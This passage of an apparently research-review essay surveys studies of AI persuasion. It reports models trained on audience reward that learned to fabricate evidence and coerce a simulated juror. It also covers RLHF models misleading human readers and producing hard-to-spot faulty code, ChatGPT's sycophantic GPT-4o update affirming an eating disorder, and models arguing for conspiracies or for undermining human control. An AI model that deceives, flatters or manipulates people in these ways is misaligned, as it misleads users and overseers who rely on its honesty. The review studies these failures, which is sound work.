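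It is also unclear how much the deception contributed to the wins. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but barely more successful. Llama's posts won more often even though they became less misleading. Perhaps the audience liked specific, confident writing, and the models sometimes added details their sources lacked. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80.

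The effect on harm also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life stories. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, and misleading sales pitches and populism rose again. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

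### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

Deception is easier to count when a model may use only a fixed list of facts. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built such a setting from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In each of 1,221 games, a model acting as prosecutor received the evidence from a real trial and sent three messages to a juror, played by a larger model. After each message, the juror reported a probability that the defendant was guilty.

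The reward was the belief shift (the juror's final probability minus the initial one) plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The main prosecutors were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which trained for 100 steps on 1,121 of the games and were tested on the other 100.

Against the stubborn juror, the smaller model's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the larger model's rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Since this juror began at 0.1, no shift could exceed 0.9, so both models ended close to the maximum. The number of fabricated claims, which had no upper limit and was not part of the reward, rose from about one per game to more than six.

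In one game, the defendants were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model, acting as prosecutor, told the juror about a handwritten note that was not in the evidence. It also cited surveillance video from a pub, which could not have existed because the trial took place no later than 1913. It distorted real evidence, misstated the legal standard of proof and said the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Wei and colleagues call this last tactic belief coercion, meaning that the prosecutor dictates the conclusion the juror should reach.

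Fabrication was more common against the stubborn juror than against the neutral one. By the end of training, the smaller model invented evidence in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73% of games against the neutral one. The behaviour also carried over to tasks outside the training, which involved persuading a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled on these tasks.

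Two features of the game probably made fabrication more effective than it would be in a real court. The juror's instructions stated that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", so the juror had no reason to doubt the video. The stubborn juror also demanded overwhelming, corroborated proof, which the historical record did not always contain. Belief coercion may also work better on a language model that has to output a number than on a person.

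The counts of fabricated claims are uncertain because they come from the same model that played the juror. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts, but they looked only at games from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misconduct, not at games from the models that fabricated most.

### Honest arguments also worked

If lying were the only way to win, training for belief shift would inevitably produce models that lie. To see which strategies worked, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games and sorted the prosecutors' approaches into 42 strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 not. They then measured how strongly the use of each strategy correlated with the juror's final belief, controlling for differences in cases, models and the prosecutors' instructions.

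Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly correlated with larger shifts. But several honest strategies also correlated with larger shifts, including logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for the listener).

This is a correlation, so it can't establish that any of these strategies changed the juror's mind. It does suggest that honest strategies could earn the models a high reward and that the training didn't favour them over dishonest ones. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that such training reinforces whichever rewarding behaviour the model finds most easily. Invented evidence may have a further advantage, because a prosecutor can run out of real facts.

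### Lies and mistakes

Wei and colleagues call a fabricated claim deception if the model can recognise it as false, and hallucination if it cannot. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from the beginning, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. In one version, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, they replayed the trial up to just before the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with the question.

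Both kinds of fabrication occurred. Claims from later in training were easier to identify as false, so the fabrications became more blatant, but models from later in training were worse at identifying the same claims. All the models made more mistakes when they answered in the role of prosecutor.

A model's answer to a later question is imperfect evidence of what produced the original claim. But the result is consistent with what Williams and colleagues saw when they gave their chatbots a private space for reasoning. Some of that reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but in most of it the chatbots justified the behaviour that training had rewarded. In both experiments, training seems to have damaged the models' judgement as well as their honesty.

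### What reduced the misconduct

Wei and colleagues tried three remedies in the courtroom game. The first was to tell the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable and which were forbidden. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of different forbidden strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Fine-tuning on 614 games without misconduct reduced the number more, by up to 45% for the smaller model when the examples came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. But the benefit shrank quickly once the models trained on belief shift alone. The models sometimes listed the forbidden strategies correctly in their written reasoning just before using them.

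The second remedy deducted 0.3 points from the reward for each forbidden strategy in a game. A prosecutor who shifts the juror by 0.86 with three forbidden strategies then scores 0.86 − 0.9 = −0.04, while one who shifts the juror by 0.5 without any scores 0.5. After 200 steps, the number of forbidden strategies per game had fallen by more than half for both models. When training began with GPT-5.4-mini's examples, it fell by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. This result is more reliable than the count of fabrications because the human reviewers had checked games from penalised models.

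The penalty made the prosecutors less persuasive than they would otherwise have become. With the penalty alone, their belief shift rose by 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% in the original experiment, which used different instructions and half as many steps. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised the gains to 31% and 49%. This combination of instructions, examples and penalty balanced persuasion and honesty best, about as well as GPT-5.4-mini itself and the larger GPT-5.5.

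Coercion fell more than distortion did, perhaps partly because the penalty depends on whether a strategy appears in a game, not on how often. The first invented fact subtracts 0.3 points, and later ones add no further penalty. Even the first produces a net gain if it shifts the juror by more than 0.3.

As a third remedy, Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor to recognise fabricated claims while it was learning to persuade. It became nearly perfect at recognising them but used almost as many forbidden strategies as before. The penalty reduced misconduct without much improving the model's ability to recognise fabrications. Failure to recognise false claims was evidently not the main cause of the misconduct, because a model that could identify them kept making them as long as the reward favoured them.

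### Harmless persuasion that spread to harmful topics

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether a developer can avoid these problems by training a generator only on honest arguments about harmless subjects. They took 1,294 arguments about 56 uncontroversial claims, removed the 280 that were deliberately deceptive and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the rest. They then had the model talk to simulated users who had just rejected a claim, but did not ask it to persuade them.

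The share of conversations in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory rose from 23% to 59%. The share rose from 25% to 33% for claims in favour of undermining human control of AI, and from zero to 4% for plainly harmful claims. In one of these conversations, a user condemned kidnapping and torture, and the model replied that such measures might sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm.

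This experiment shows that a habit of arguing can spread well beyond the topics on which a model learned it. It does not show what training on reactions would do, because the model learned by imitating written examples, with no audience and no reward. Chang and colleagues counted attempts to persuade but did not measure whether those attempts would have changed anybody's mind. They tested only one small model and used another language model as the judge.

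### Evidence from real people

Most of these experiments are open to the objection that language models played the audience. A simulated juror accepted surveillance video in a trial from before 1914 because its instructions ruled out doubt. Real customers can look up a product, return it or warn others. El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might punish fabrications that the simulated audience let pass. A generator could also learn tricks that work only on other language models.

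Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to people, at least partly. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained model, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), nearly the same as the 55.9% rate with the simulated audience. This is evidence that the simulation predicts which pitch people prefer, but it does not show that they preferred the misleading pitches, which made up only 2.6% of the trained model's total.

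Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested deception on people more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. They used two reward models based on human judgements, neither of which was meant to encourage deception. One predicted how people had evaluated arguments about the same kind of question, and the other predicted which of two chatbots' replies people would prefer.

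Experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and earned twice as much when they were right. Training raised their approval of the model's answers by 6 percentage points with the first reward and 9 with the second, but the answers were hardly more accurate. When the model was wrong, the share of readers who believed it rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward and from 47% to 70% with the second. After training with the first reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

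The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. In a second experiment, a model earned rewards for writing programs that passed two simple tests, which stood in for the checks people tend to make. Its faulty programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for, and student programmers approved them more often.

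Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the deception from the model's internal activity. Their method had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did no better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models. This failure is easier to understand if the misleading answers were partly mistakes that the models failed to recognise, as some of the courtroom fabrications were.

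The readers worked under time pressure and the stakes were low, but they were real people with a financial incentive to find the truth, and the training used ordinary methods. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the simulations are that training for human approval can increase deception. The simulations are more informative about what happens when exploitable users or stubborn jurors make harm especially rewarding.

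### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of fresh data and the model's memory of earlier conversations.

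Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI does not describe that signal or say how much weight the ratings had. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate the hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits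 this exchange to Bloomberg.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations that could influence a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive response from users.

That trial was poorly suited to finding the problem, because OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such trials and also used them in the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on both. The experts' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

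The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

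The episode is much weaker as an experiment than the others. Several things changed at once, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account gives the rate of harmful replies before and after the update. The episode also covers only one update, so it can't show whether further rounds of training would have made the model worse.

This case adds evidence from a real product, with ratings from its users. The company had safety tests and expert reviewers, and did not intend to cause harm. Even so, a model trained with a reward that favoured agreeable answers passed every formal check and reached the public within two days.

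Users could see that ChatGPT's praise was absurd, and many complained, which helped to limit the failure. By contrast, the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted most of the wrong answers, even though they had a financial reason to look for errors. If an update made ChatGPT's mistakes more convincing instead of its praise more lavish, ratings might rise in the same way, but far fewer users might complain and alert the company.

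## How persuasive AI has become, and what made it so

To tell whether a new version of a chatbot has become more convincing, researchers need many conversations and a comparison group, because the user in any single conversation might have changed their mind anyway. Several large trials since late 2024 have included both.

### Measuring a change of mind

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what somebody believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, in which the persuader bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Because the distinction depends on the method rather than the result, a message that persuades nobody can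 still be manipulative, and rational persuasion can still lead somebody to a bad decision.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance either to a conversation in which a model generates arguments for a position or to a control group that has no such conversation. Participants rate their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. Because the groups are formed by chance, any large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the conversation. If the conversation group averages 62 afterwards and the control group 52, the belief shift is 10 points.

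An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement. It also reflects people's views immediately after the conversation, unless the researchers contact them again later.

### The Levers trials

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest trials of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A typical combination of model and instructions shifted beliefs by 9.4 points.

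GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The trials varied several features of the models separately, so it is possible to compare what each one added:

| Change | Extra belief shift, in points |
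|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, frontier models | 0.6 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

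Open models are models whose parameters anyone can download, and frontier models are the leading companies' most capable models. Training after the initial phase raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%.

Personalisation added little to persuasion, despite years of concern about political messages tailored to each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, fine-tuning it on conversations labelled with personal data, and using a reward model that took this data into account. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than one point.

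### Two million times the computing power

The figure of 1.6 points (1.59 before rounding) comes from a straight line fitted to 17 models whose initial training differed more than ten-thousandfold in computing power. Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, so multiplying the computing power by m adds

1.59 × log₁₀ m.

To gain 10 points, a developer would need to multiply computing power by 10^(10/1.59), or about two million. The slope's 95% interval is 1.07 to 2.13, which gives factors from about 50,000 to about two billion. If developers increased computing power tenfold every two years, they would take more than twelve years to reach the central estimate. At least along this line, exponential growth in computing power therefore produces only linear growth in persuasion.

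But the line describes the average effect of making models bigger, so it does not limit what better training methods can add. The newer version of GPT-4o shifted beliefs by 3.5 points more than the older one, though the two were probably the same size. OpenAI had changed only the later training, by methods it has not published. On the fitted line, the same gain would take about 160 times the computing power.

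Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, size hardly predicted persuasiveness. Each tenfold increase in size added an estimated 0.32 points, and the true effect could easily have been zero. The newer GPT-4o shifted beliefs by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, although both were thought to be considerably larger than GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation they tested shifted beliefs by 15.9 points overall, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The overall figure is 6.5 points above the average for the trials. On the fitted line, a gain that large would take about 12,000 times the computing power, but the combination required only methods that already existed in 2025.

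### Choosing among a dozen replies

The reward model in these trials was a version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations, each labeled with how much the person's opinion had moved, to predict the final belief shift from the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies (20 in the last trial) and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-n selection.

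With this method, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters shifted beliefs by about 9 points, up from about 6. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger and more expensive. A model this small can run on an ordinary laptop, where no company's safeguards apply, although the reward model that made it so persuasive was a large commercial model.

Frontier models gained much less, and the researchers suggest that this is because their replies were more alike. If the replies' effects follow a bell curve and are predicted perfectly, the best of 12 replies is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. Selection therefore adds half as many points for a model whose replies vary half as much in their effect. Selection also added fewer factual claims for frontier models, about 0.3 per conversation compared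 with 1.2 for the open models.

A small gain from selection means that frontier models' replies to one set of instructions include few that are much better than the rest, not that the models are close to the limit of persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues chose only among replies written under the same instructions, and expect that choosing across different instructions would have worked better. They also collected people's reactions only once and did not retrain the reward model on conversations it had helped to shape, so the trials measure only one round of the feedback loop.

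Which training method works best remains unsettled. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no clear effect in the Levers trials, but a similar approach worked for Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already lost most of its tendency to refuse requests. They fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, mainly to remove the rest of that tendency, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. In October 2026 they reported how 835 Americans had responded to the resulting texts.

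Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the average attitude change from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The final stage raised it only to 0.185. This small gain does not establish a plateau, because the final stage used pairs from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples and so had no new human reactions to learn from. With about 175 people in each group, the trial was also too small to rule out a further gain of up to about 0.24 standard deviations.

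The result also deserves some caution because it conflicts with most other trials. GPT-4 had instructions to be persuasive and a profile of each reader, yet it did no better than neutral text. Participants read fixed texts rather than holding conversations, and Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their analysis.

### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model in the Levers trials one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set, which was to provide facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on moral values, or on the sympathetic questioning that some political canvassers use, did worse than the simple instruction.

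The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, with each additional claim associated with another 0.3 points. The changes that increased the number of claims often made them less accurate. Across all the trials, an automated check rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the accuracy of open models by 2 points.

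False claims did not seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones had no greater effect. A model trying to produce many facts seems to run short of true ones quickly, as the prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' courtroom game probably did.

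In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about, and allowed the models to lie. The models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants also rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative.

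This danger had fairly simple remedies. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them, and later corrections reversed the effect on participants' beliefs. But such remedies depend on whoever controls the model wanting to use them, and that person can just as easily delete an instruction to be accurate.

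### Newer models compared with campaign advertisements

The newest models in the Levers trials date from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The models argued about the federal minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees. The study measured the proportion of people who took the model's side afterwards, so its percentage points are not comparable with points on the 0–100 scale.

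In the August experiment, conversations with four models raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points, while an earlier experiment implied a gain of about 5.9 from a similar video. These comparisons are not quite equal, because the videos lasted a minute at most and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 generally the least, but even Grok was more persuasive than the videos. Earlier research in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

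Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the growing persuasiveness to recent gains in general capability, but their figures for the two generations of models show less of a trend. On the minimum wage, the effect rose from 15.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 16.7 for Sonnet 4.5, and from 11.7 for GPT-4.1 to 14.5 for GPT-5, while Google's newer Gemini model did slightly worse than its older one. Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, and its effect fell from 12.7 to 10.7 although the model was the same. In the second experiment, the models argued in both directions, always against the participant's view, and such a change in design can affect the results as much as several months of progress.

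The benchmark also casts doubt on how much facts matter to persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le tested the instruction that had worked best in the Levers trials and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect dropped from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers shifted opinions no further than others, while those that urged people to act, for example by calling a representative, shifted them more. These last two findings are correlations, and a model may urge action mainly when a person already seems to agree.

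### Against debaters and canvassers

People are a harder benchmark than advertisements because they can respond to what the other person says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders, who included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional fundraisers. The four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The debaters could choose their issues and prepare in advance, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000.

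In the first two experiments, the models shifted beliefs by an average of 13.9 points, more than any group of humans did. The fundraisers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they shifted beliefs by 5.9 points less than the models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments. They also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters.

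| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each reply | Belief shift compared with unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When restricted to human speed and length, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its advantage without those limits seems to come more from the number of claims it makes than from skill. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants could barely tell false claims from accurate ones, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated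 to their sense that their partner had lied.

If the advantage comes from quantity, its growth is limited by how much people will read. Six messages of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which take roughly seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so participants spent about half of it reading. If an AI wrote ten times as much, reading it would take them more than an hour.

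Each extra claim also adds less. If the whole 4.2-point difference between the restricted and unrestricted AI came from the number of claims, and the effect rises with the logarithm of that number, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. The first doubling, from 12 claims to 24, requires 12 more claims, but the third, from 48 to 96, requires 48 more. A model might still improve in other ways, such as by choosing better claims, though it was presumably already doing some of this.

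The last experiment measured donations of real money. Eighteen fundraisers from a British company that had spent seven years collecting for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that giving away part of a pound may reveal little about larger decisions.

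Most of the effect on beliefs had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign could repeat the conversation, but nobody has yet tested whether repetition preserves the effect or adds to it.

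These results give a rough measure of progress. Models instructed to use facts shifted beliefs by 10.6 points in the Levers trials in 2024 and 2025, and by 13.9 points in the later experiments, which used the same strategy. Both sets of experiments took place in Britain and used a scale from 0 to 100, but the later ones covered only ten political positions, so the choice of issues could account for some of the difference. Even if the whole difference is progress, it is an increase of about a third in roughly a year, far slower than the growth researchers have measured in cyber capability.

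### Attempted and successful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted how often a model used manipulative methods, which none of the trials above did, and measured the effect on people separately. They ran nine studies in Britain, the United States and India, in which 10,101 people made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read a set of one-sided cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one choice. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent information.

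Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was instead instructed not to deceive anyone. The second figure measures Gemini's propensity to manipulate without being told to. The most common tactics, appeals to fear or guilt and attacks on an opposing group, need not involve a false statement, so an instruction to be truthful may not prevent them.

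The large difference in tactics had little effect on results. On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, but the manipulative version did no better than the other. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them or getting people to put money at stake. In the health task, it persuaded more people to switch to the other supplement.

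Some tactics may even have backfired. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged others. As with the strategies in the courtroom game, these correlations don't establish cause. For example, Gemini may have resorted to guilt when a person was already resisting.

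The results also varied by subject and country. Gemini was most effective with investments and least effective with health. The health result may be due more to the cards than to the subject, since the cards in that task took the form of user reviews, which made them unusually persuasive. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. A developer who tests a model only on American political opinions would therefore learn little about how it might affect an Indian investor.

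The weak link between manipulative tactics and results is mildly reassuring for a generator that learns from people's reactions. It would earn no reward for appeals to guilt that drive people away, although it might for disparaging other people. A model's success or failure at persuading people also doesn't show whether it is manipulating them, so a developer has to measure both.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

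The participants in all these trials took part for pay and knew they would have to read or discuss something. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

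For the next eight weeks, one group had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end of the eight weeks, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their opinion.

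The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects correspond to shifts in support for a payment of $1,500 a month of about 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it relates to jobs, money and AI, and they expected nearly every user to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to every user's home screen, but by the end 40% of users had still never seen basic income mentioned.

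Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. If the hidden instructions had no effect on the 40% who never encountered the subject, the effect on the other 60% was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The assistant mentioned basic income in passing, at most once in a session, while the open chatbot argued about nothing else. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some of the hidden remarks came weeks before the final survey.

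A preliminary test supports this explanation. During the first month, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So the assistant could influence people who discussed the subject at length, even without arguing openly.

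The experiment is the strongest evidence so far that laboratory trials overstate how persuasive a chatbot can be in everyday use. But it covered only one issue and one cautious strategy. A company that cared less about detection could have its assistant raise the subject more often, at the risk of annoying its users. Velez and colleagues argue that such overt persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash.

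### The dispute over influence in the world

Some people doubted the laboratory results before this experiment appeared. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them. Tadepalli's explanation, given in the essay's subtitle, is that "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

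Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that campaigns have to pay for that attention. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving would be useful to a campaign but would not transform an election.

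Persuasiveness still matters when attention is scarce, because the number of people a chatbot persuades is the number it reaches multiplied by the fraction it persuades. If it costs $5 to get somebody to talk to a chatbot and the chatbot persuades one person in ten, each persuaded person costs $50. Persuading one in five would halve that cost, and so would halving the cost of reaching people. But the fraction persuaded can't exceed 100%, while the number of people reached can vary by a factor of thousands. The June 2026 trials tested people who had already agreed to a conversation, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for large-scale influence.

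Others argue that the experiments understate what the models can do. Academic research takes months, so published trials usually test models that developers have already replaced. Researchers must also follow ethical rules that a fraudster or a hostile government would ignore. Linch, who sets out the arguments on both sides, cites the University of Zurich's secret experiment on the Reddit forum changemyview. OpenAI had found that hired raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from that forum. When the Zurich researchers used GPT-4o on the forum itself, their accounts reached about the 98th percentile at changing users' minds.

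The live bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, which a laboratory would not normally allow. These lies may explain some of their advantage. The percentiles may also differ partly because of how they were measured, since judging an argument's quality is different from being persuaded by it. The forum's users had also invited people to argue with them, so the result shows what AI can do outside the laboratory when its audience is already willing to listen. That is consistent with the sceptics' explanation too.

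Linch estimates that AI persuasion, taken broadly enough to include building relationships and inventing ideologies, is somewhere between the level of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the trials. That lack is hard to interpret, because successful covert persuasion would leave few traces and elections have no control group. An effect of 1 percentage point, the estimate for hidden persuasion on basic income, would be practically impossible to notice without a trial, even if it were real and affected millions of people.

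For predicting harm, the most important difference between persuaders may be whether they already have an opportunity to persuade or must wait for one. An assistant that helps with recipes and spreadsheets has few opportunities to argue about basic income. A fraudster's chatbot needs only a small fraction of people to reply, and it can spend the whole conversation persuading them. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need testing. People who turn to a chatbot for these raise the subject themselves, and many come back every day.

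## Task length as a measure, and the doubling of cyber capability

The persuasion trials measured belief shift on a scale that ends at 100 points. Researchers who study whether AI systems can break into computers often measure the time a human expert would need for the same task, which has no upper limit. Their curves rise far more steeply than the persuasion curve, partly because of this difference in units.

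### From test scores to task lengths

Most tests of AI systems report the percentage of tasks solved, which cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%. Equal increases in the score also may not reflect equal increases in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can usually rank two models but cannot establish how much better one is. For example, if a test measured success at making scientific breakthroughs, going from none to a few would matter far more than any later increase.

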